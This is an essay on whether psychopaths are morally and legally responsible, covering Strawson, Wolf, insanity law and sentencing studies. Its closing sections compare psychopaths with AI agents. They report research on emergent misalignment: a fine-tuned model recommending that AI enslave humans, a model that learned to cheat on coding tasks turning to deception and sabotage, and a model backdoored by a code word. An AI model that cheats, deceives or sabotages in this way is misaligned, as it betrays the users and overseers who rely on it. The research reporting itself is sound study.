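Even if philosophers never agree on whether the petrol-station robber was irrational, the attendant must decide whether to resent him, and a judge must decide what to do with him. Most recent work on these decisions starts from *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture by the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) about what resentment responds to. Strawson observed that it may hurt just as much when someone treads on your hand by accident as when he does it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more.

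### Resenting a person and managing him

Strawson called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness "reactive attitudes", because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. He distinguished two kinds of plea that make us give up resentment. Some, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", show that a particular injury involved no ill will, though we would still resent the same man if he did it on purpose. Others, such as "he's only a child" or "he's a hopeless schizophrenic", suggest that he isn't a suitable person to resent. We then take what Strawson called the objective attitude and think of him as someone to cure, train, control or avoid. We can still pity or fear him, fight him or negotiate with him, but we can't resent or forgive him, or quarrel or reason with him.

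Strawson mentions the "moral idiot" among the people we see in this way. Most of us resent it when people disregard our interests, feel indignant when they disregard someone else's, and feel guilty when we do the same. He thought that anyone who had one of these reactions fully, without a trace of the others, would be either a moral idiot or a saint. Some psychopaths may come close to being moral idiots in this sense. *Moral responsibility in psychopathy* (Ramplin and Ayob, 2017) reports that the philosopher Jonathan Glover interviewed psychopathic patients in a high-security hospital and found that they had a morality of fairness and rights that did not come from empathy. A patient like this who was outraged when a nurse favoured someone else, but felt nothing about the person he had stabbed, would have resentment without guilt.

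On Strawson's view, finding a cause for the robbery would not in itself be a reason to stop resenting the robber. Everything people do may have causes that make it inevitable, but we could hardly treat everyone we know as a patient. He thought we take the objective attitude towards abnormal people because they are unable to take part in ordinary relationships, not because we believe their conduct was determined. But he doesn't say how severe this inability has to be. Colin, the invented fraudster, has married four times and befriends everyone he cheats, so he can clearly take part in relationships up to a point, though his wives might say he never really did.

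How people treat Colin doesn't settle the question either. Prison staff may find it easier to manage him than to resent him, but Strawson points out that we can take the objective attitude towards normal people too, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of dealing with them.

### The dictator's son

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987), the American philosopher Susan Wolf used an imaginary case to ask whether a person is responsible for values he did not choose. JoJo is the favourite son of a cruel dictator. As a boy he spent his days watching his father, admired him and came to share his values. He now sends people to prison or to the torturers on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he reflects on it, this is the sort of man he wants to be.

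Wolf argued against the theory that people are responsible for whatever they do from desires and values they endorse. JoJo meets that condition, but she doubted that he was responsible, because a childhood like his would have warped anyone. Requiring people to have created their own values would not help, since nobody does that. She proposed instead that a responsible person must also be sane, which for her included being able to know right from wrong. A woman who got all her values from decent parents did not choose them either, but unlike JoJo, she can recognise a bad one and correct it.

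Wolf uses "sane" much more broadly than a doctor would. She suggested that the slave owners of the 1850s were also less than fully responsible, so her condition would partly excuse many people who had nothing medically wrong with them. She also took her verdict on JoJo to be what people think before studying philosophy. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) tested this in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, and their data do not seem to support her. This weakens one of her reasons for thinking JoJo doesn't deserve blame, though a survey can't show that he does.

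JoJo's upbringing explains his cruelty, but many psychopaths have no such history. Ramplin and Ayob describe a fictional psychopath, John, whose parents are both teachers and whose siblings have never been in trouble. At 13 he burned down his father's shed with all his trophies inside. A year later, after an argument with his brother, he took the collar off his brother's dog and let it out. He presumably removed the collar because he knew the dog would be harder to identify and so less likely to come back, which would hurt his brother more. Wolf would ask whether John could also see his brother's pain as a reason not to do it.

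### The case for excuse

Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, argued in 1977 that psychopaths can't see this. On his account, understanding a value takes more than knowing what other people say about it. It also takes some sense of why anyone would care, which a person gets by living among people who love, grieve and feel ashamed, and by sharing some of those feelings. Duff later described a criminal trial as a way of calling someone to answer for what he did, and punishment as a message of condemnation that the offender ought to be able to understand. A prison sentence might still frighten John, but if he can't understand the condemnation, the sentence can't serve the purpose that Duff thinks justifies punishing him.

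Like Strawson, R. Jay Wallace thinks that when we blame someone, we hold him to a demand. In 1994 he argued that this is unfair unless the person has the ability to grasp moral reasons and to control what he does in the light of them. Suppose a shop reprimands a colour-blind assistant every time he puts the red wool with the green. He might become more careful and start asking his colleagues for help, but it would still be unfair to blame him for not seeing the difference. Similarly, blame might improve a psychopath's behaviour and still be unfair to him.

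Both arguments depend on an inability that the experiments have not clearly established, since most psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Neil Levy's *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) tries to avoid relying on this inability. Levy argues that even if psychopaths know what morality requires, their actions express less ill will than the same actions would if someone else did them.

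Levy compares the psychopath to an anthropologist who knows the rules of the people she lives among but does not think they bind her. If she breaks one, she does not go against her own idea of right and wrong, as a local would. She does have a reason not to upset her hosts, but Levy sets this aside because a psychopath would not see it as one. He then imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who can't be bothered to help hunt down an escaped slave. He breaks a rule that everyone around him considers moral, and we don't think worse of him for it. Levy says that, from the psychopath's own point of view, breaking the rule against assault is no different. He grants that an assault hurts somebody and that the psychopath knows it, but thinks the psychopath is not ignoring a moral reason, because he never saw the pain as one.

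Levy's other argument concerns what psychologists call mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's own future. He thinks many psychopaths are bad at it. They remember emotional material less well than other people, and one prisoner said he planned to pursue four careers, including surgery and flying planes, though he was qualified for none of them. Levy thinks killing a person is worse than killing most animals because death ends a person's plans. Someone who hardly has plans of his own may not grasp this. One murderer in Hare's book said that his victim had "learned a hard lesson about life", as if the dead man could still use the lesson. Levy concludes that such a killer intends only the kind of harm that other people intend when they hurt an animal, and deserves less blame than an ordinary murderer.

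As Levy acknowledges, the memory results may only reflect weak emotion, because ordinary people remember upsetting things better than dull ones. The argument also fails for Hare's sailboat swindler, who made his money from the couple's plan to own a boat and so must have understood that they had plans. Levy accepts that psychopaths who plan well may deserve more blame. But he replies that bad planners are more likely to commit murder and assault, so his argument would still cover many of the worst crimes.

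### How much ability blame requires

David Brink (2013), in *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy*, thinks that we can fairly blame someone only if he had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. He must have been able to recognise that the act was wrong and to act on that knowledge, and nobody must have coerced him. Brink also gives a formula for how much punishment someone deserves:

P ∝ W × R

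In the formula P = W × R, P is the punishment deserved, W is how wrong the act was, and R is how responsible the person was for it, from 0 to 1. If the petrol-station robbery rates 10 for wrongness, a fully responsible robber deserves 10 units of punishment and a half-responsible one deserves 5. A fully responsible shoplifter whose theft rates 1 deserves 1, so the half-responsible robber should still get a much heavier sentence than the shoplifter. The numbers are invented and nobody knows how to measure R, but the formula shows how a serious crime can merit serious punishment even with a partial excuse.

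Brink insists that blame depends on whether someone has these abilities, not on whether he uses them. Everyone who knowingly does wrong fails to respond to a reason, so if that failure were an excuse, we could never blame anybody. But it is hard to say how strong the abilities must be. We can't require someone to respond to every good reason, because such a person would never do wrong. Requiring him to respond in at least one possible situation would be too little. Brink imagines a woman whose agoraphobia is so severe that she would leave her house only to save her life. She could respond to that one reason, but it would be harsh to blame her for not going out to prevent a minor theft. He settles for someone who regularly recognises good reasons and acts on them, and admits that this is vague.

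The psychopathic men in Meffert's experiment responded almost normally to other people's feelings once the researchers asked them to try. If that response reflects real empathy, they have at least part of the ability but usually don't use it, and Brink would not count that as an excuse. But a man who responds only when prompted may not respond regularly. Brink doubts that we should excuse psychopaths, given what we now know about them.

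### The case for blame

T. M. Scanlon and Matthew Talbert don't think blame requires this ability. Scanlon holds that blaming someone means judging that his attitudes damage his relations with other people, and changing one's own attitude to him because of this. The attendant might stop wishing the robber well, or refuse to help him later. This would make sense whether or not the robber could have thought differently. Talbert adds that the robber knew the wood would hurt the attendant and treated this as no reason to stop. Talbert thinks this shows contempt, which the attendant can reasonably resent even if the robber was never able to see the reason. He argues against Wallace that blame can be a protest as well as a demand, and that it isn't unfair to protest against someone who can't change.

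David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, doubts that the robber shows contempt. He imagines aliens who share most of our morality but also think it wrong to walk on grass, because of what this does to the grass. We know that grass bends and breaks when we walk on it, and we walk on it anyway. We aren't contemptuous of the grass, because we can't see why its bending should matter. If a psychopath is equally unable to see why our pain should matter, he isn't contemptuous of us either.

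The comparison is unconvincing because the robber has more in common with the attendant than we have with a lawn. He knows from experience what it is like to be hit, he would object if someone did it to him, and he knows that the attendant is like him in this respect. So Talbert seems to be right about the robber, unless the robber was as puzzled by other people's fear as some of Hare's subjects were.

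Heidi Maibom argued that psychopaths reason badly, but she thinks the law should not excuse them. By her count, at least 15 of the 20 items on Hare's checklist are moral failings, so excusing a man because he is a psychopath comes close to excusing him for being bad. She also doubts that psychopaths lose control when they kill. Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter classified the crimes of 125 Canadian murderers in 2002. They judged that over 90 percent of the psychopaths' murders were mainly a means to something else, such as money, sex or revenge, compared with about half of the other murders.

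Badness is surely no excuse, but Duff and Wallace want to excuse the psychopath for an inability, and that inability may be what made him bad. Maibom's argument works better against a doctor whose only evidence of the inability is the bad behaviour. Even Cleckley, who thought his patients had a serious disability, came to regret giving readers the impression that these patients were blameless.

### Character and accountability

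One way to reconcile the two sides is to distinguish two kinds of responsibility. In 1996 Gary Watson called them attributability, which means that an act expresses someone's character, and accountability, which means that the person is a fitting target of blame and punishment. We could then correctly call a psychopath cruel even if it were unfair to resent or punish him. The two kinds are easy to confuse because people usually talk about holding someone responsible when they are blaming him, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes, following Watson.

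Watson had earlier written about a real murderer, Robert Harris. In California in 1978, Harris shot two teenage boys to use their car in a bank robbery, then ate their unfinished hamburgers. Watson describes the crime first and then Harris's childhood, including his father's violence, his mother's rejection and his sister's memories of how affectionate he had once been. Most readers are appalled by the crime and then feel sorry for the child Harris had been. Watson thought that this pity complicates their anger without replacing it, partly because they begin to wonder what they would have become in the same home. A causal explanation can thus make people less comfortable blaming someone, even if it doesn't show that he had no reason to act otherwise.

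Shoemaker also accepts that a psychopath's acts express his character but denies that he is morally accountable. He argued in 2011 that psychopaths are insensitive to some moral reasons because they lack certain emotions, and so are not morally responsible for ignoring those reasons. He thought they might still be criminally responsible, because a person can obey the law merely to stay out of prison.

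Finlay objects that this argument depends on which emotional ability psychopaths lack. Shoemaker had said that they understand other people's feelings but do not share them. In that case, the robber knew that the attendant was frightened and in pain but was unmoved. Finlay thinks it would be "too easy to escape being blameworthy" if being unmoved were enough. The robber would have a better excuse if he did not understand the attendant's feelings, but this is not the deficit that Shoemaker described. Finlay thought the evidence favoured a lack of understanding, partly because of Blair's study of the moral/conventional distinction, though he noted that others disputed it. That evidence now looks weaker, so it is more likely that many psychopaths understand other people's feelings and are unmoved by them, which makes Finlay's worry about easy excuses more serious.

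Finlay then suggests that psychopaths might be morally but not criminally responsible, the reverse of Shoemaker's verdict. Someone who asks why he should care about other people could also ask why he should care about himself next year. If a psychopath can't vividly imagine his own future in prison, the threat may not deter him, and it would arguably be unjust to punish him for crimes he had no power to avoid, though it would not be unjust to think badly of his character. Finlay sees a weakness in this argument, because courts punish particular crimes, and a man who was bound to commit some crime might still have avoided the one he is being punished for.

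Finlay and Shoemaker disagree less than they seem to. Finlay uses "moral responsibility" to mean being open to the judgement that one did wrong and has a bad character, which is close to what Watson calls attributability. Shoemaker agrees that psychopaths are responsible in that sense.

### Insanity and diminished responsibility

In 1962, the year of Strawson's lecture, the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, published the Model Penal Code for states to copy. Its insanity test excuses someone who, because of a mental disease or defect, lacked "substantial capacity" either to appreciate that his conduct was wrong or to make it conform to the law. The M'Naghten rules had covered only what the accused knew, and this test added self-control. Because the word is "substantial", a jury can acquit someone who did not lack the ability completely.

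"Appreciate" could also broaden the test. A law textbook's *§ 25.04 Definitions of "Insanity"* explains that even "know" has a narrow and a deep meaning in this context. In the narrow sense, a woman who can say "I was strangling her" and "I knew I was doing something wrong" knows what she did. In the deep sense, she must also be able to judge her act by its effect on others and take in how terrible it was. On the deep reading, many psychopaths might count as insane.

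The drafters seem to have foreseen this, because they excluded "an abnormality manifested only by repeated criminal or otherwise antisocial conduct". This rules out the circular diagnosis Wootton described, in which a man's assaults are the only evidence of the disorder that is supposed to explain them. But because of the word "only", Colin's lawyer could argue that his abnormality also shows in his shallow feelings and lack of remorse, which are not crimes. Some states have therefore gone further. Oregon, for example, excludes any abnormality that consists solely of a personality disorder.

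American law has since narrowed the insanity defence in general. John Hinckley shot President Reagan in 1981, and a jury acquitted him under a test like the Code's. Congress responded in 1984 by removing lack of self-control as a ground for the federal defence and requiring a severe mental disease. In *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed Kansas to convict people who intended to kill even if mental illness had prevented them from recognising that the killing was morally wrong.

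The law review article *An End to Insanity* argues that modern insanity tests, fairly interpreted, would excuse the vast majority of people who commit serious crimes. This is less exaggerated than it sounds, because a burglar who avoids thinking about the family whose house he is robbing also appreciates little of the wrong he is doing. A defender of the Code can reply that the burglar could appreciate it if he tried. The article proposes acquitting only people who lacked criminal intent because of their mental problems, or whose delusions, if true, would have given them a defence such as self-defence. The petrol-station robber and nearly every psychopath would be guilty under this rule.

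English law allows a compromise, but only in murder cases. Since 1957 a defendant with an abnormal mind has been able to plead diminished responsibility, which reduces murder to manslaughter and lets the judge choose the sentence. In 1960 the appeal court considered the case of Patrick Byrne, who had strangled a young woman in a Birmingham hostel and mutilated her body. Doctors described him as a sexual psychopath who found it very difficult or impossible to control his violent desires. The court replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter but kept his life sentence.

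Under rules in force since 2010, the abnormality must arise from a recognised medical condition and must have substantially impaired the defendant's ability to understand what he was doing, judge rationally or control himself. It must also explain the killing, by causing it or contributing significantly to it. Jurors who accept the plea accept a partly causal explanation of the killing and still convict the defendant of a serious crime. Ramplin and Ayob say this plea is the only defence likely to succeed for a psychopath charged with murder in England. They find that doctors and courts tend to prefer partial responsibility, while philosophers tend to favour a complete excuse.

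Ramplin and Ayob give an argument for continuing to blame people like John. His parents' anger about the shed may have taught him a rule about respecting them, even if he did not understand the reason for it. If we stopped blaming psychopaths, they might lose their only chance of developing morally. That is a good reason to express anger towards a boy of 13. But someone who blames John to improve him is training him, and Strawson counted training as a way of managing people. The argument therefore shows that blame might be useful, but it does not address Wallace's complaint about fairness.

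### Acquittal with secure confinement

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks courts should find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity, or under some similar rule, and confine them securely in special institutions. He holds that accountability requires the ability to recognise reasons and to regulate one's behaviour by them, and thinks psychopaths mainly lack the ability to recognise moral reasons. His evidence is their weak automatic reaction to words such as "murder", which he takes to show that they do not appreciate moral wrongs. The institutions would aim at treatment and management instead of retribution. He expects this to reduce harm to guards and other prisoners, and perhaps to allow shorter sentences for less dangerous offenders.

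On treatment, he cites the work of Michael Caldwell, a psychologist at a secure centre for young offenders in Wisconsin. In 2006 Caldwell and colleagues compared 56 boys with psychopathic traits who went through the centre's intensive programme with 85 similar boys who got the usual treatment elsewhere. Over the next two years, the boys given the usual treatment were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence. The study did not assign the boys at random, though the researchers tried to correct for this, and a programme that works for teenagers might not work for a man of 44.

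The proposal depends heavily on the priming experiments, which are open to other interpretations. Even if Sinnott-Armstrong is right about appreciation, the confinement raises other problems. A prison sentence for fraud has an end, whereas a hospital could keep Colin for as long as doctors considered him dangerous. If he faced four years in prison, he would be foolish to plead insanity. The state would then have to impose the verdict against his will, or the institutions would hold almost no one except people facing life sentences.

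The state also has to justify keeping him. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man found not guilty of burglary by reason of insanity. His doctors later said that he was no longer mentally ill but had an antisocial personality and might be dangerous. The Court ruled that Louisiana could not keep holding him on that basis. Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that psychopathy would count as a mental illness under his proposal, so it would justify both the acquittal and the confinement. That would be consistent, but whether a man ever goes free could then depend on his score on Hare's checklist, and experts for opposing sides often score the same man differently.

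One reader of Sinnott-Armstrong's article argued that society may need to restrain a dangerous person without claiming that he deserves it, and Sinnott-Armstrong agreed that restraint differs from retribution. If Colin is in the institution only because he is dangerous, the state has no reason to make his life unpleasant, and he should have comforts that many people would be angry to see him get.

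### Causal evidence at sentencing

Most psychopaths who go to trial are convicted, so evidence about what caused their condition matters mainly at sentencing. In 2009 an Illinois jury had to decide whether Brian Dugan should die for the rape and murder of ten-year-old Jeanine Nicarico in 1983. He had pleaded guilty and was already serving life for two other murders. The neuroscientist Kent Kiehl, who had scanned Dugan's brain, testified for the defence that Dugan scored close to the maximum on Hare's checklist and that his brain activity was abnormal in ways typical of psychopaths. The judge let Kiehl explain the results but not show the jurors pictures of Dugan's brain.

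An expert for the prosecution pointed out that Kiehl had made the scans 26 years after the murder. The abnormality might therefore have developed after the murder. The scans also could not show whether Dugan had been unable to hold back or merely didn't care. The jurors reached a decision in less than an hour, then asked for more time and for transcripts of the testimony, including Kiehl's. The next day they sentenced Dugan to death. His lawyer still thought the brain evidence had made the case much harder for the prosecution. Illinois abolished the death penalty in 2011, and Dugan's sentence became life in prison.

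Nobody can tell from a single trial what the jurors would have done without the scans. In 2012 Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery published an experiment that tested the effect of such evidence. They asked 181 American state judges to sentence an imaginary man who had beaten someone with a gun during a restaurant robbery, leaving the victim with brain damage. All the judges read expert testimony that the man was a psychopath. Some also read that a gene and abnormal brain development had contributed to his condition.

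| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and biological cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence | 13.93 years | 12.83 years |
| Judges who listed at least one mitigating factor | 29.7% | 47.8% |

The biological evidence reduced the average sentence by just over a year, or about 8 percent. But the average sentences with and without it were both well above the nine years or so that the judges said they normally gave for this kind of crime. Most judges, 86.7 percent, also listed factors that made the case worse. Some thought that a man with a lasting brain defect was less to blame but also more likely to offend again, so they had to weigh a reason for a shorter sentence against a reason for a longer one.

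The result is a little odd if Morse is right that a cause does not excuse by itself. Both groups of judges had read that the man was a psychopath, so the evidence about the gene should have made a difference only if they learned something from it about what he was able to do. Perhaps some of them took it as evidence that his lack of feeling was a real disability and not a pose. They may also have made the common mistake of thinking that conduct with a known biological cause is less a person's own than conduct whose cause nobody has looked for.

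In 2015 Johannes Fuss and colleagues ran a similar experiment with German judges. The biological evidence did not shorten the average prison sentence, but judges who saw it considered the man less responsible, and more of them ordered him confined to a psychiatric hospital. German courts can keep an offender there for as long as he remains dangerous, so a brain scan presented to win leniency could lead to longer confinement.

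## 2012 to 2026: the comparison with artificial agents

In the past decade or so, writers have compared psychopaths with artificial agents, which are computer systems that choose actions to reach a goal. A 2018 headline called one system "the world's first psychopath AI". Researchers can retrain an artificial agent, copy it a thousand times and look at its inner workings. They can therefore often find the cause of its bad behaviour more easily than with a prisoner, but it is much less clear that there is anyone to blame.

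### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom saw nothing paradoxical about a brilliant machine whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make paperclips. "More or less" allows for exceptions, such as a system too simple to represent a complicated goal.

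Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, so the thesis can be true even if Michael Smith was right that fully rational agents would all come to want the same things. A machine that cared only about paperclips would then lack rationality in Smith's demanding sense, but it could still plan better than everyone else.

Human psychopaths support a small part of the thesis. Hare's sailboat swindler was clever and knew what he was doing to the couple, so cleverness and knowledge do not guarantee concern for other people. This is a fair reply to someone who assumes that an intelligent machine would automatically be kind. But psychopaths have ordinary human intelligence and mostly ordinary human goals, such as money, comfort and beer. They lack a common concern but have no strange goal in its place. Their example can't show whether a mind far more intelligent than ours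 would develop that concern. The thesis is only about what is possible, so neither it nor the example of psychopaths shows what goals a real machine is likely to have. Those depend on how people build and train it.

Many psychopaths plan badly, but this does not count against the thesis either. The case of Damasio's accountant suggests that human planning depends partly on feeling, so a person who lacks feeling may plan badly. A machine's planning need not depend on feeling, even if a human's does.

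### Nerantzi's two shared properties

Elina Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, argues that AIs and psychopaths share two properties apart from being frightening.

The first is that they lack moral emotions, such as remorse, guilt and compassion, but can imitate them. A customer-service program can detect from a caller's words that he is angry and produce a soothing reply without feeling anything, and a manipulative psychopath may do much the same. The second is that their instrumental rationality is intact. Nerantzi means the standard textbook agent, which engineers design to choose whatever action best achieves a given goal. If the goal is to win at chess, such an agent might blackmail its opponent. She calls psychopaths and AI agents "amoral calculators" and compares both with *homo economicus*, the perfectly self-interested person of economic theory.

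She grants that the differences are large. Psychopaths are conscious and can feel pain, and there is not enough evidence that any AI system is conscious or can feel pain. A psychopath is therefore the kind of being that could feel guilt but doesn't, while an AI agent, on her account, could not feel it at all. People can also choose and reconsider their own goals, whereas the agents she describes select actions to reach goals that someone else has set.

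The difference in goals seems to weaken the analogy more than she allows. She describes both psychopaths and artificial agents as calculating their own interest, but an agent that only pursues an assigned goal has no obvious interest of its own. The petrol-station robber wanted the beer for himself, whereas a program that blackmails a chess player because its user told it to win is more like an unscrupulous employee serving an employer.

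Her evidence about psychopaths' moral deficits is also weaker than she suggests. She relies on Blair's study of the moral/conventional distinction and writes that psychopaths treat all wrongs as conventional. Blair's patients mostly did the opposite, treating conventional wrongs as moral, and later studies have largely failed to find the deficit. Meffert's experiment suggests that some psychopaths can empathize but seldom do.

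The claim about rationality has a more obvious problem. The PCL-R items, which Nerantzi lists in a footnote, include impulsivity, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term plans. Dean, the invented robber, scores the maximum on all three, and Cleckley's patient Max threw away the freedom he had patiently won.

Nerantzi avoids these cases by limiting her comparison to "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but not erratic. On the checklist, they score very high on Factor 1 and only slightly high on Factor 2. The limit is reasonable, but it selects psychopaths who plan well, so their good planning is not a discovery about psychopaths. It also means she takes her two properties from different groups. Most of the evidence that psychopaths lack moral emotions comes from prisoners and patients, many of whom plan badly. She has to look outside prison for evidence of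 good planning, and even there it is mixed. She cites the study of managers by Babiak and colleagues as a sign that such people often succeed in business, but the more psychopathic managers got poor ratings for their accomplishments.

Colin, the invented fraudster, comes closest to the person she describes, but even he lost his parole because he failed to report. An AI agent that plans well and feels nothing is a purer example of an amoral calculator than almost any human psychopath. The popular analogy could therefore lead people to expect psychopaths to be as efficient as chess programs, or to expect AI agents to give themselves away by recklessness, as Dean would.

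### What the analogy implies about responsibility

Nerantzi argues that people should be consistent in how they judge AI agents and psychopaths. Most writers on AI deny that an AI agent could be morally or criminally responsible, partly because it has no moral emotions. Yet courts regularly convict psychopaths, who are supposed to lack moral emotions too. She does not argue that AI agents are responsible for what they do, or that psychopaths aren't.

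If a lack of moral emotions is a good reason to exempt AI agents, it is also a reason to excuse psychopaths, and the insanity defence should cover them. But if courts are right to convict psychopaths, a lack of moral emotions is not enough by itself to exempt an AI agent. Nerantzi leaves the choice open and thinks it depends on what criminal law is for. People who want convictions to reflect accurately whether someone deserves blame will care about what the defendant can feel. People who see the law as a tool for social cooperation will care more about whether the community treats the defendant as someone who can follow its rules.

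The argument from psychopaths to AI is stronger because it claims only to remove one obstacle to holding AI agents responsible. Nerantzi says that others, such as their lack of sentience, may remain. The argument from AI to psychopaths is weaker because people have many reasons to exempt a program from responsibility. It can't suffer, it has no life of its own, and someone else chose its goals. We therefore can't learn much from the exemption about how much moral emotions matter. To find out, we would need an artificial agent that was like a person except that it lacked moral emotions, and no such agent exists.

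Nerantzi also considers the objection, common in writing on AI, that it would be pointless to punish something that can't suffer. She cites a 2016 study that found psychopaths have a higher tolerance for pain, and suggests that anyone who takes the objection seriously should consider whether it applies to psychopaths too. But prison punishes people mainly by taking away their freedom, and Colin would hate that however well he tolerated pain. Nerantzi also raises the possibility of penalties that work on purely economic motives. Such a penalty might well change the behaviour of an agent that feels nothing, just as a fine changes the behaviour of a company, but in Strawson's terms it would be a way of managing the agent, not of resenting it.

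Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that a moral agent need not be conscious, but that existing AI systems are not moral agents because they lack moral understanding and do not respond to moral reasons. On this view, moral agency depends on how a system deals with reasons, which researchers can at least try to test.

### Good answers and good reasons

Most tests of morality in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, check whether a model gives acceptable answers. In *Nature* in 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors called this moral performance and distinguished it from moral competence, which requires giving the answers for morally relevant reasons. A model could perform well without being competent, which they call the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it as copying the surface form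 of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Cleckley had the same worry about patients who could glibly say that they understood right and wrong.

Haas and colleagues describe two further problems in their roadmap. A moral decision depends on many considerations, some of them not moral, and their importance changes with the context. People around the world also disagree about morality, so a model that they all use can't be judged against a single set of correct answers. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision for which one would want proof of competence first.

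The roadmap recommends tests that try to break a model's reasoning as well as tests that try to confirm it. If a model recommends giving a liver to the sickest patient instead of a donor's nephew, a tester could change the nephew's name, which should make no difference, and then make the nephew the sickest patient, which should reverse the answer. A model that only reproduces familiar sentences about fairness might fail either test. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) mentions a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases.

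Other researchers have tried to divide competence into parts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise most tests for giving models stories in which the moral features are already obvious. They test whether a model can pick out the relevant features, decide how much each matters, say why, reach a coherent judgement, and notice when it needs more information. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation should fail under detailed questioning. This would catch a crude imitation, but a better one might be able to answer the challenges too, and many decent people can't defend their moral views step by step.

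Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that many tests measure only what a model appears to value, not whether it can apply a principle to a case. They cite a study in which models answered consistently within each of two moral questionnaires, but their general statements of value conflicted with their judgements of particular wrongs. Psychopathic people seem to recognise wrongs but give less weight to preventing harm. Models seem to show the opposite pattern, readily endorsing good values but applying them less reliably.

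### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, compared what 13 language models wrote about moral dilemmas with the actions the models chose. The six dilemmas included the runaway train and Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. The researchers asked the models to answer immediately, to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, and repeated each version three times, producing more than 600 answers. Other language models then assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages.

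| Stage | Share of model answers | Typical share among people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: punishment, self-interest, others' approval | 4% | about 30% |
| 4: law and social order | 10% | about 50% |
| 5–6: abstract principles | 86% | about 20% |

The models' stated reasoning mostly matched the actions they chose, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to give high-minded justifications for choices that the scorers placed at Stage 3 or 4. Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling. They suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning but not the reasoning itself, and they call this moral ventriloquism.

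The measure of decoupling is doubtful, however. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it at almost any stage, so it is hard to say what a Stage 3 choice is. Plain contradictions would be a clearer measure, such as an answer in which life matters more than property but Heinz should not steal. The "action" was also only another part of the model's answer, unlike the case of the petrol-station robber, who might have said that hitting people was wrong and then hit someone.

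The researchers also found that each model reasoned at nearly the same stage in every dilemma, and concluded that the models were not really responding to the problems. But a philosopher might reason from principles about all six dilemmas and still reach a different verdict on each. The scoring is another weakness, because the judges were also models, and the researchers acknowledge that training may have led them to favour the same high-minded language that the tested models use. The figures for how far the models differ from people are inconsistent, though the table clearly shows a large difference. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

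The study does show that high-minded moral talk is easy to produce, since even Ministral 8B, a very small model, averaged above Stage 5. Kohlberg's method could already overrate an articulate psychopath, and it seems even less suitable for a system that has learned from a huge amount of human argument.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had accidentally made a language model broadly malicious. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which someone asks for computer code and gets code with a hidden security flaw. The examples never mentioned ethics. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, including a recommendation that AI enslave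 humans and dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

As a comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on equally flawed code, but in these examples the person asked for the flaw, to use in a computer security class. This copy did not become malicious, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. It also mattered whether the code would harm someone who had not agreed to it.

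Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues soon produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Betley's team published a version of their work in *Nature* in January 2026 and reported that some models gave harmful answers in up to half of cases. Late in 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks became more likely to deceive and sabotage in other settings. The researchers could largely prevent this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, though it still cheated.

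As a causal explanation, this is far better than anything in the research on psychopathy. It offers the kind of independent evidence that would answer Wootton. Researchers can give copies of the same model different training and compare the results, whereas they can't give children different upbringings to see which of them become callous. They can also look for the defect directly inside the model. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity in the affected models that was also strong when a model read quotations from morally dubious characters. The models gave harmful answers more often when the researchers strengthened this pattern, and less often when they weakened it.

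Even though the cause is well established, describing the model's character adds a prediction that a narrower description misses. If the extra training had only taught the model a habit of writing bad code, the harm should have stayed in the code. If it taught the model to behave like someone who secretly harms people who trust him, we would expect the harm to spread to medical advice, but not when the user had asked for the flaw. The results fit the second description. One plausible explanation is that, in the text models learn from, people who do one kind of harm on purpose often do others.

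This sort of character is very different from Colin's, though. The OpenAI researchers could undo most of the change with a few hundred examples of good behaviour, while Colin has cheated people for decades. Betley's team also trained a model to give malicious answers only when a particular code word appeared, and it otherwise seemed normal. It is hard to say what character such a model has. Even where describing a model's character helps predict its behaviour, the description supports at most what Watson called attributability, and leaves open whether anyone could fairly hold the model accountable.

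### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

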